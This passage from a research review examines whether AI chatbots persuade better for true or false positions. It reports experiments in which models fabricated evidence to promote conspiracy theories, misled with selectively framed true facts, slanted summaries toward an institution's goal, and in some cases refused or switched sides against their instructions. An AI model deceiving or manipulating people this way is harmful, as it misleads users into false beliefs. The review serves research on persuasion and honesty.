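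These surrenders don't explain the role of confidence, which looked slightly stronger when Jones and colleagues excluded them. But the overall truth advantage shrank slightly and fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The smaller estimate is probably too low, since an advisor may give up because the participant has seen through a bad argument.

Discussion doesn't always favour the right answer. For a few questions, including whether 0.999… equals 1, the wrong answer was easier to argue for. The two are equal, but the proof is less intuitive than the objection. Alexander's example of a pay raise for Congress is similar.

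Older evidence also suggests that true arguments are no more persuasive than false ones when people only read them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to write short explanations of why a headline or trivia statement was true or false. In their experiment with 1,192 participants, deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, although logically invalid explanations were less credible. But one of their published examples wrongly treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so the correct explanation that these boxes are bright orange counts as deceptive. If other items had the same problem, some of the persuasiveness attributed to deception came from correct explanations.

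### Stronger persuaders

The truth advantage may also shrink as persuaders improve, because stronger persuaders depend less on having a good case. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this pattern when a single AI adviser tried to convince an AI judge of an answer. As the advisers became more persuasive, those arguing for wrong answers gained relatively more, and the judges became less accurate.

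The gap between humans and GPT-5 in experiment 4 supports the same conclusion, but it may exist because people are bad at lying. Each human advisor had answered the questions before learning which side to argue. In the final conversations, advisors arguing for a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally given that answer, and 26% if they had originally given the right one. Discomfort with arguing against one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation, however, because human advisors did best, at 74%, when they argued for the right answer to a question they had originally got wrong.

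If stronger persuaders do have a smaller truth advantage, these results overstate the advantage to expect from current systems. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and AI companies have since released far more capable models.

### Truth or the model's own answer

Another problem with reading these results as evidence about truth is that, in the AI conversations, the right answer was also the one the model would have given if asked directly. GPT-5 may argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, perhaps because its training data contain more arguments for it. If so, Jones and colleagues point out, truth might have little advantage on questions where models aren't already biased towards it, either because the truth can't be learned from the training data or because a developer has deliberately biased the model against it.

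Human advisors did at least as well arguing for the right answer when they had originally got the question wrong as when they had got it right, which suggests that an advocate doesn't need to have believed the truth to benefit from it. The same may not hold for a language model. A direct test would compare how well a model argues for its own mistaken answers and for the correct ones, but capable models make few mistakes on quiz questions. The problem is more serious on disputed subjects, where a model may still have a default opinion but no answer key can show whether that opinion is right.

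### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in the four experiments earned nothing for being right. In a separate experiment in February 2025, the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned £10 bonuses. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader knew the correct answers to the factual questions and steered the quiz taker towards them on some questions and away from them on others. Other questions were forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise, and for these the persuader saw only the recent trend. A follow-up tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from December 2024, and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories.

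| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Steered right | Steered wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Both models changed accuracy more when they argued for wrong answers than when they argued for right ones. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points with wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 with right ones, while DeepSeek lowered it by 17.5 and raised it by 8.3. The larger drops don't necessarily mean that false arguments were more persuasive.

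But people who already get 70% of the questions right have much more room to get worse than better. Claude's 12.2-point gain amounts to correcting 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, while the 15.1-point drop it caused amounts to spoiling 22% of those that would have been right. The corresponding figures are 34% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% and 11% for humans. By this measure, every persuader had a truth advantage. Without the 12 questions that over 90% of people got right by themselves, Claude also had an advantage in raw points, raising accuracy by 15.3 and lowering it by 10.9.

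The quiz may have favoured the truth because quiz takers knew more of the answers. One question asked whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, and even an excellent persuader will struggle to argue for the wrong answer. Participants were close to guessing on the questions that Jones and colleagues used, so they had less knowledge to help them resist a wrong answer.

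Claude was more persuasive than humans when arguing for either right or wrong answers, while DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong ones. On the trivia questions that all the persuaders faced, quiz takers chose the right answer 94% of the time when Claude argued for it, 92% when DeepSeek did and 90% when a human did. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose that answer 40% of the time with Claude, 35% with DeepSeek and 28% with a human.

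In these figures, the gap between right and wrong answers is smaller for more persuasive persuaders, as one would expect if skill can make up for a bad case. However, the rates for right answers were already close to 100%, so a better persuader had room to improve mainly on wrong answers. The DeepSeek figures also come from different participants, so small differences are hard to interpret.

### Whether listeners learn who to trust

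Stafford's optimism about AI persuasion depended on people no longer trusting models that prove unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this by varying the advisor's track record. People learned from that record when they were given feedback. In experiment 1, an advisor that had been right four times in a row won the final conversation 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. In experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

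Students in experiment 2 rated the always-wrong advisor as making incorrect statements more often than the always-right one, but this didn't change how much they relied on its advice. Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell whether a bad advisor was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

The results of the quiz with bonuses were more hopeful. Quiz takers didn't learn the correct answers until the end, yet they became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who accepted its right answers hardly changed. The pattern was similar with a DeepSeek persuader. These quiz takers had a reason to be careful and knew more of the answers, so they could check the persuader's claims in a way that people can't when they ask about something they know nothing about.

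### What it cost in accuracy

The arguments for right and wrong answers differed far more in accuracy than in persuasiveness. Jones and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5.5, to label what the AI advisors said. The advisors made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations where they argued for a wrong answer and in 7% where they argued for a right one. They made misleading statements in 68% and 5%, respectively. These are shares of conversations, so they don't measure how much of an advisor's argument was false.

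The contrast is clearest for GPT-5. In experiment 4, its success rate in the final conversation was 63% for wrong answers and 78% for right ones. But across all its conversations, it made false statements in 96% of those for wrong answers and under 5% of those for right ones. Almost half of the right-answer conversations with false statements were about a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. In these, GPT-5 repeatedly gave a height for Mount Everest that was several times too large. People made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, including the claim that Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Most of these human errors were avoidable, since GPT-5 argued for right answers more successfully than people did and with far fewer errors.

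However, the prompts in all these experiments allowed the AI to lie, and none rewarded accuracy, so neither figure for GPT-5 is a point on the persuasion–accuracy frontier. Without a truth constraint like the one Costello and colleagues added in their work on conspiracy theories, the results can't show how many participants GPT-5 would have persuaded of a wrong answer using only true statements.

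Advisors who could lie had no need to mislead with true statements, so the transcripts provide little evidence about that tactic. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement but no false one. Even that count is uncertain, because the human raters who checked the labels often disagreed about what was misleading.

An advisor could probably replace more false statements with true ones on some questions than on others. An advisor arguing that 0.999… is less than 1 could accurately point out that 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are all less than 1, and that adding another nine never brings the number up to 1. It is much harder to think of a true statement that supports the claim that a jar of sourdough is half full on day 5.

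## Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The quiz experiments did not require claims to be accurate. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which they instructed chatbots to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and in one of them they also required the chatbot to use only accurate claims.

A conspiracy theory, as defined here, is a theory that two or more actors have coordinated in secret, in a way that is of public interest but not public knowledge. Such a theory can be true, but most of the ones people bring up are false, so a chatbot usually has strong evidence when it argues against one and weak evidence when it argues for one.

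The experiments grew out of earlier work on debunking. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Some then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first, which included a follow-up, belief was still just as low two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of the 128 claims in a sample of conversations as true and the other as misleading.

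About 1.2% of these participants, or roughly 26 people, had named a conspiracy that was real, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. GPT-4 Turbo didn't measurably reduce belief in these conspiracies, and its effect differed significantly from its effect on belief in the others. This was an early hint that persuasion depends on the evidence behind a position, but the group was so small that the effect could have been anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The bigger open question was whether an AI could argue people into a false theory as effectively as it argued them out of one.

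### The same kinds of theory, argued both ways

In the 2026 experiments, each participant named a theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. An AI reworded the theory as a single sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. Costello and colleagues then randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued the theory was true ("bunking") or one that argued it was false ("debunking"). Conversations in the first three experiments typically took five to six minutes.

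The researchers chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of it. If the chatbot had changed the minds of more believers than sceptics, the reason might have been the people and not the arguments. Unsure people can also move a long way towards either belief or disbelief.

Experiment 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse a request. Experiment 2 used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. In both experiments, the prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Experiment 3 also used the standard model, but its prompt removed that permission and added a truth constraint, which required the chatbot to use "accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

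The accuracy figures in the table are average ratings, from 0 to 100, that an AI fact-checker gave to the claims supporting the chatbot's assigned side.

| | 1: safeguards removed | 2: standard model | 3: truth constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Belief change, arguing for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Belief change, arguing against it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
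| Accuracy, arguing for | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy, arguing against | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Explicitly false claims, arguing for | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Explicitly false claims, arguing against | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When the chatbots could lie, there was no detectable truth advantage. The results are consistent with an advantage of at most about 1 point in experiment 1 and 3.6 points in experiment 2. Yet in experiment 2, the claims for the theories were almost 20 points less accurate than the claims against them. OpenAI's safeguards also made little difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, the same share as the retrained model.

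The absence of a truth advantage fits Jones and colleagues' results with quiz questions, where the advantage was close to zero for people who were about 50% confident and grew with confidence. Costello and colleagues studied only people near the middle of the scale. Someone who is sure that the Moon landings happened, and can say why, might be much harder to persuade that they were faked.

Participants also didn't seem to notice that they were being misled. In experiment 1, they rated the strength of arguments for the theories 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for arguments against them. They said they had learned more from the chatbot that promoted the theory and found it more collaborative, but no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading ones. Participants may have rated the promoting chatbot higher partly because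 it agreed with them, since everyone had picked a theory they found somewhat credible.

### What the truth constraint changed

The constraint raised the accuracy of claims supporting the theories by 18 points, to within about 4 points of the claims against them. The effect of arguing for a theory fell by 62% between experiments 2 and 3, while the effect of arguing against one fell by 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Once both sides were making mostly accurate claims, the debunking chatbot was about 2.4 times as persuasive as the one arguing for the theories.

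This is the pattern one would expect if support for a position shapes the persuasion–accuracy frontier. GPT-4o could argue accurately for a well-supported position and stay almost as persuasive as before, but it lost most of its effect when it had to argue accurately for a poorly supported one. The loss was larger when it argued for a conspiracy theory because those arguments started out much less accurate and had to improve more, not because each extra point of accuracy reduced persuasion more. That reduction was about 0.4 points when the chatbot argued for a theory and 0.7 when it argued against one, although the second figure rests on a loss that may not be real. These results don't locate the frontier, because a different prompt or a better model might have persuaded more people with equally accurate claims.

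The constrained and unconstrained chatbots never appeared in the same experiment, so comparing them requires some caution. Costello and colleagues recruited separately for experiment 3, whose participants were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in experiment 2. They didn't preregister experiment 3 separately, and they treat all its results as exploratory. But if the new participants had been harder to persuade in general, debunking should also have become less effective, and it barely did. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, age also had no reliable link with how far people's beliefs moved. A more serious ambiguity is that the new prompt both withdrew permission to lie and required the truth, so the drop might not be due to the truth requirement alone.

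The overall figure of 4.6 points also combines two very different kinds of conversation. Under the constraint, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in only 85.2% of the conversations where it had to. In the other 14.8%, belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points. The average effect x in the conversations where it did as instructed must therefore satisfy

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives about 7.8 points. Costello and colleagues' own analysis puts it at 64% of the effect of the standard model in experiment 2. So when the chatbot actually argued for the theory, the constraint removed roughly a third of its persuasiveness and left the rest.

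The total fall of about 7.4 points can be divided between the two kinds of conversation. Those that didn't promote the theory made up 14.8% of conversations and ended about 26 points below the average in experiment 2, so they account for 3.9 points of the fall. The weaker effect in the remaining conversations accounts for the other 3.5. Weaker persuasion was therefore nearly as important as the chatbot's failure to follow the instruction, although Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to that failure.

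The chatbot's first substantive reply determined how each conversation was classified. If the chatbot began by promoting a theory but later changed course, the conversation still counted as promotion, so the true effect of sustained advocacy may be somewhat above 7.8 points.

GPT-4o may have complied mostly when a theory was fairly plausible, and plausible theories may be harder to debunk. To make the comparison fairer, Costello and colleagues identified the theories that GPT-4o would have promoted if asked and excluded debunking conversations about any others. Debunking was still more persuasive by 3.1 points (uncertainty range 0.1 to 6.1), about half the 6.4-point difference in the full sample. The truth advantage was therefore small among theories the constrained chatbot would argue for, and might be close to zero.

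### Changing sides

Costello and colleagues read 60 of the conversations in which the constrained chatbot hadn't promoted its assigned theory. Often it started to present accurate information about the theory and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory then fell about as much as when the researchers had told the chatbot to debunk it from the start.

GPT-4.5 did something similar with the sourdough question. In both cases, the chatbot had to give reasons, and the available reasons supported the other conclusion. A human advocate who saw this coming could stop talking or change the subject, but a chatbot that composes its case as it goes may already have conceded the point.

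OpenAI's safety training could also be the cause, if an instruction to be truthful makes GPT-4o more likely to try to correct a conspiracy theory. Training alone can't explain the result, because the same model promoted the theories 97% of the time when the prompt allowed it to lie. But the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot lacked good facts or whether the word "truthful" made it revert to its usual position.

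A chatbot that changes sides is worse for whoever assigned the position than one that refuses, because it leaves undecided participants more opposed to that position than before. This backfire comes from a good case for the opposite view, which makes it different from the weak evidence effect.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the conversations where the constrained chatbot did promote the theory, it still raised belief by about 8 points. Only 5.9% of its checkable claims were false. Each conversation had about a dozen such claims, so this averages to fewer than one false claim per conversation, compared with about three in experiment 2.

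GPT-4o made about as many claims per conversation under the constraint (12.0) as without it (12.6). These averages cover both sides, but they give no sign that GPT-4o ran out of things to say, as an advocate in the 20-fact model eventually would. It more likely replaced strong invented evidence with weaker true evidence. An advocate can invent a document that proves exactly what it needs, but real documents usually support only a related claim.

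Costello and colleagues think the chatbot was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put true claims next to each other so that they implied a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot arguing that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks could accurately say that American military leaders once proposed staging attacks to justify a war with Cuba. The government rejected that proposal, known as Operation Northwoods. The proposal makes the theory seem less outlandish, but it isn't evidence of who planned the attacks in 2001.

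To check whether promoting a theory depended on false claims, the researchers ranked the conversations in each experiment by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in experiment 1, 11.5 in experiment 2 and 5.1 in experiment 3, close to the averages of 13.6, 11.9 and 4.6 for all conversations. Within an experiment, a more accurate case for a theory was about as persuasive as a less accurate one.

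This is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't need many falsehoods to promote a theory, but weaker evidence of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The quarters are relative to each experiment, so the most accurate quarter in experiment 1 may include many claims that would have stood out as poor in experiment 3. Accuracy also varied by topic. A chatbot can argue accurately and persuasively for a theory with some real evidence behind it without misleading anyone, and such theories may be over-represented among the accurate conversations. A single false claim can also matter if a participant finds it decisive.

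*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides more direct evidence of how models slant true facts. It uses 160 invented scenarios in fields such as finance, health care and law. In each, a model is given six facts to treat as true, three for a decision and three against, and is asked for a short summary to help someone decide. The model writes one summary as a neutral assistant and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. The second prompt doesn't ask the model to mislead, so any difference between the summaries shows the effect of the goal alone.

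The 12 models achieved the goal by putting favourable facts earlier and describing the facts in more flattering language, for instance by writing that a cost was "just" $8,900. DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode had the strongest slant. Its effect on language was equivalent to describing about three in ten facts favourably, compared with about two in ten for GPT-5.4. The models almost never achieved the goal by leaving facts out. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest shift, the change was about one fact in every 11 summaries.

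A fact-checker would pass nearly all of these summaries. But omissions are unusually easy to spot in this test, because the model has only six facts to summarise. In an open conversation about a conspiracy theory, the chatbot can choose from everything in its training data, and a participant has no list to check its selection against. Omission could therefore be much more common there. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only the text, so their results can't show how much the slanted summaries would change people's minds.

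### Why debunking lost so little

The debunking chatbot in experiment 2 was allowed to lie, but only 4.5% of its claims were explicitly false, so requiring accuracy could hardly weaken its case. Further experiments by some of the same researchers, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), help explain why that case worked. These experiments involved 2,193 believers in conspiracy theories and changed one feature of the standard debunking conversation at a time.

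Debunking worked about as well when researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they presented the exchange as a debate. It still worked when an instruction roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, and when the AI sent only a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. The only change that substantially weakened debunking was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It could still say that the theory was false, but it had to rely on methods such as rapport and storytelling.

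In one of the versions that kept its effect, the prompt told the AI to inform participants and not to persuade them. This goes further than a truth constraint because it removes the goal of persuading. For a well-supported position, the most persuasive response may be nearly the same as the most informative one.

The single message contained reasons, unlike the one-line hints in the quiz experiments, so giving reasons may matter more than discussing them. However, all the participants in *Just the Facts* were being talked out of a theory, so its results don't show that false arguments would have been less persuasive in a single message.

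If debunking works by supplying evidence, it should be less effective when there is little evidence to supply. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in the days after two attacks. The public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and had slightly more information after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. They compared an AI that tried to debunk participants' theories with one that discussed something unrelated, and with a plain list of the known facts.

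Compared with the unrelated conversation, debunking lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump attack and by 7.5 after Kirk's death. These effects are about half as large as those for mostly older theories in 2024, as we would expect if the available evidence limits how persuasive an AI can be. But the models and participants also differed, and the extra information about Kirk's killer seems to have made debunking hardly any more persuasive.

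The fact list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated conversation did. The AI knew little more than the list contained, but it had several times the list's effect because it applied those facts to each participant's own theory. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than when it debunked older theories, and more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked questions and recommended credible sources. Participants believed their theories less afterwards, but their trust in the official explanation didn't increase, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one.

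The 20-fact model doesn't account for arguments that rely on missing evidence. Even when little is known, an opponent of a new theory can truthfully say that nobody has produced evidence for it, and a supporter can truthfully list the questions that officials haven't answered. No AI argued for the theories in those experiments, so it isn't clear which side gains more from a shortage of facts.

### Four newer models

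Experiment 4 in the main series tested whether other companies' chatbots behaved like GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, all leading models at the time. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence, so their own training was the only restraint. The table covers the conversations in which the chatbot had to argue for the theory.

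| Model | Belief change | Tried to promote the theory | Explicitly false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

The three models that complied were more persuasive than GPT-4o had been, although they also wrote about twice as much. When arguing against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was somewhat more persuasive when promoting theories and Gemini when debunking them, so the true side had no consistent advantage.

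Of the three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. It made false claims about half as often as Gemini, and its effect was 7 points larger. Three models can't establish a general rule, since they differ in writing style and much else, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that more invention always means more persuasion. Gemini may have made false claims that didn't help it persuade, in which case it could have been much more accurate and just as persuasive.

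GPT-5.2 almost entirely failed to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its claims were nearly all accurate, even though the prompt invited it to make things up. On average, participants who talked to GPT-5.2 when it was instructed to promote their theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

So a highly capable model can behave as if under a truth constraint without anyone adding one, but three of the four companies hadn't built theirs to do so. GPT-5.2 may have judged each theory against the evidence, or it may have learned to oppose anything that looks like a conspiracy theory. The second habit would give the same results here, because nearly all the theories were false, but it would also lead the model to argue against MK Ultra, which was real. Developers' rules about assigned positions can produce either habit,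 so GPT-5.2's refusals don't directly measure how hard the theories were to defend.

### What participants would tell other people

Before and after the conversation in experiment 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues counted participants as publicly supporting the theory if their post favoured it and they rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50 out of 100.

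Debunking had a large effect on these posts. The share of participants who would publicly support their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. Promotion was much less effective. Public support rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It rose by about 4 points with Gemini, well within chance, and fell by 20.8 with GPT-5.2. Even when Costello and colleagues counted only conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts roughly three times as much as promotion did.

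This asymmetry appeared even among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, being true helps a claim get shared even though it doesn't help it get believed, and an experiment that measures only belief would miss this effect.

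Embarrassment is another possible explanation. Supporting a conspiracy theory in public can make a person look foolish whether or not the theory is true, so what people post may depend on how respectable a position is rather than on the evidence for it. To separate the two, researchers would need to test false positions that sound respectable. The posts were also hypothetical, though earlier research has found that stated intentions to share predict reasonably well what people actually share.

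### Corrections and large changes of mind

For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory then got a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a second chatbot that had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in experiment 1, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in experiment 2, to 3.2 points below. One participant in experiment 2 had been 49% sure that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence and fell to 10% after the correction.

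In experiment 4, people who had talked to a debunking chatbot went through the same procedure, and the effect of debunking persisted, so the correction wasn't simply reversing whatever participants had heard last. Outside an experiment, though, people rarely learn within minutes that a chatbot has misled them or get a point-by-point rebuttal. The procedure also targeted specific false claims. If the first chatbot had misled people with accurate claims, the second would have had to restore the missing context, which is harder.

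Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the side the evidence supports. In experiment 1, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion persuaded many people that their theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost completely. The same pattern appeared in experiment 4.

The rating scale may explain part of the difference. Belief started at 55 on average, so participants had slightly less room to move up than down. Someone who began at 65 couldn't rise by 40 points but could fall by that much. This wouldn't have much effect on average changes of around 13 points, but it matters for changes of 40. Comparing only people who started at exactly 50 would remove the problem.

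### How well conspiracy theories stand in for weak support

The argument that evidence explains these results depends on the theories being poorly supported, and the AI fact-checker did rate about nine in ten of them false. The experiments are therefore a good test of positions with very little evidence behind them, but they included too few true theories, or theories with mixed evidence, to show how persuasion changes as the evidence gets stronger.

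A single score can also cover several claims with different levels of support. The COVID-19 lab-origin hypothesis, one of the common topics, includes both an accidental leak, which informed people still debate, and the deliberate release of a weapon. Someone who names a theory like this may be unsure about one part and right about another. If a chatbot raises their belief by making accurate claims about the better-supported part, it has not clearly misled them.

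Using the same AI judge for the claims and the conclusions could also introduce errors. The judge searches the web, where most reliable pages about a conspiracy theory reject it, so it might mark down an accurate but obscure claim because the claim appears mainly on pages that promote the theory. That would make the case for the theory look less accurate than it is, and the remaining 4-point gap in experiment 3 might not be real. The judge could also make the opposite error and accept a plausible invented detail that no page contradicts. The human fact-checker in 2024 rated only claims against conspiracy theories, so that check provides no evidence about claims in favour of them.

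Costello and colleagues sorted the theories into 18 topics and estimated the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 38.7 for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job. Because the gap adds the two effects together, a topic can have a large one because it is easy to promote, easy to debunk or both.

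A better test would compare how much a truth constraint weakens the case for a faked Moon landing and the case for a laboratory accident. If the evidence behind a theory is what matters, the constraint should weaken the Moon landing case much more. If it weakens both equally, the likelier explanation is that GPT-4o argues less forcefully for anything that resembles a conspiracy theory.

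## Contested political issues and election candidates

A chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory usually has little real evidence to use, but a chatbot on either side of a political issue can find true things to say. Whether the UK should build houses on low-quality green belt land, for example, is not a question with an answer anyone can look up. Two sets of experiments, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, measured how persuasive chatbots are on political questions and how accurate they stay.

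In the *Science* experiments, which had 76,977 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for 707 positions on British politics. Ten came from YouGov polls, including support for reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The other 697 covered a much wider range, and some were based on topics on YouGov's website. For others, GPT-4o wrote two left-leaning and two right-leaning policies on each of 90 subjects, such as asylum reform and council tax.

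### Persuading with more claims

The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was its *information density*, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation, not counting obvious ones. Chatbots prompted to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those prompted only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

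Density, meaning the number of factual claims the AI made, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across combinations of model, prompt and training, and 75% among models their developers had trained for conversation. The pattern also held when Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the number of claims with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned. Still, the prompts differed in more than the number of claims they produced. There were also only eight prompts, so the correlation between density and persuasion across them, estimated at 0.77, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

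Overall, the AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to drop when chatbots made more claims. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower under this prompt in one experiment and 10 points lower in another.

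Training for persuasion reduced accuracy less. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, on 56,283 earlier conversations. Two of Meta's Llama models then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

The third experiment compared four models on the same set of positions. The table shows how they did without any extra training for persuasion.

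| Model | Persuasion effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 88.8% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 76.2% |

The three OpenAI models roughly form a persuasion–accuracy frontier, along which accuracy falls by about 4 points for each extra point of persuasion. Grok-3 is well below this frontier, since GPT-4.5 was both more persuasive and 12 points more accurate.

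More capable models can be both more persuasive and more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training for conversation. Among these, models built with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive and 5 points more accurate. The trade-off in the table may therefore partly reflect how OpenAI trained the models shown there.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

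The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, but they also made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Participants therefore heard roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1. Hearing about three times as many accurate claims could explain the extra persuasion, even if the inaccurate ones had no effect.

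Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, while persuasion rose by a statistically insignificant 0.3. GPT-4o had probably written most of those conversations, and it was more accurate than the Llama models, so they may have become more accurate by imitating it. Before this training, the Llama models must have been less accurate than they could have been at the same level of persuasion.

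In another test, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever a lie would persuade better than the truth. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than when they told it to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so this is a weak test of whether lying makes the model more persuasive.

They also compared all the conditions statistically and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims never predicted greater persuasion. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more. This comparison may understate how persuasive false claims are, because a model that gets its facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways, and Grok-3 could be an example.

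Together, these results suggest that the false claims were mostly a by-product of trying to supply more information. They don't show how much a truth constraint would reduce persuasiveness, because none of the chatbots had one. The 4.9-point improvement is also small compared with the 18 points the constraint added to GPT-4o's accuracy when it argued for conspiracy theories.

The chatbots made fewer than six claims in an average conversation and still got 16% of them wrong. Almost any serious policy has six true things in its favour, so they weren't simply running out of evidence either, as the advocate in the 20-fact model eventually does. The facts-and-evidence prompt may have added to the errors by asking for information that would probably be new to the user, because a model is more likely to get an obscure statistic wrong than a famous one.

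### What an average over 707 positions hides

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned positions at random, so each model and prompt was tested on a similar mix. The comparisons between them are therefore fair, but the results are averages over the whole mix. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. That average could come from a 12.5-point drop on every position, or from no drop on half of them and a 25-point drop on the rest. Only the second pattern would suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on what the chatbot is arguing for.

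About 49% of the 697 positions leaned towards Labour, 31% towards the Conservatives and 20% towards neither. This political balance doesn't solve the problem, because two left-leaning policies can have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

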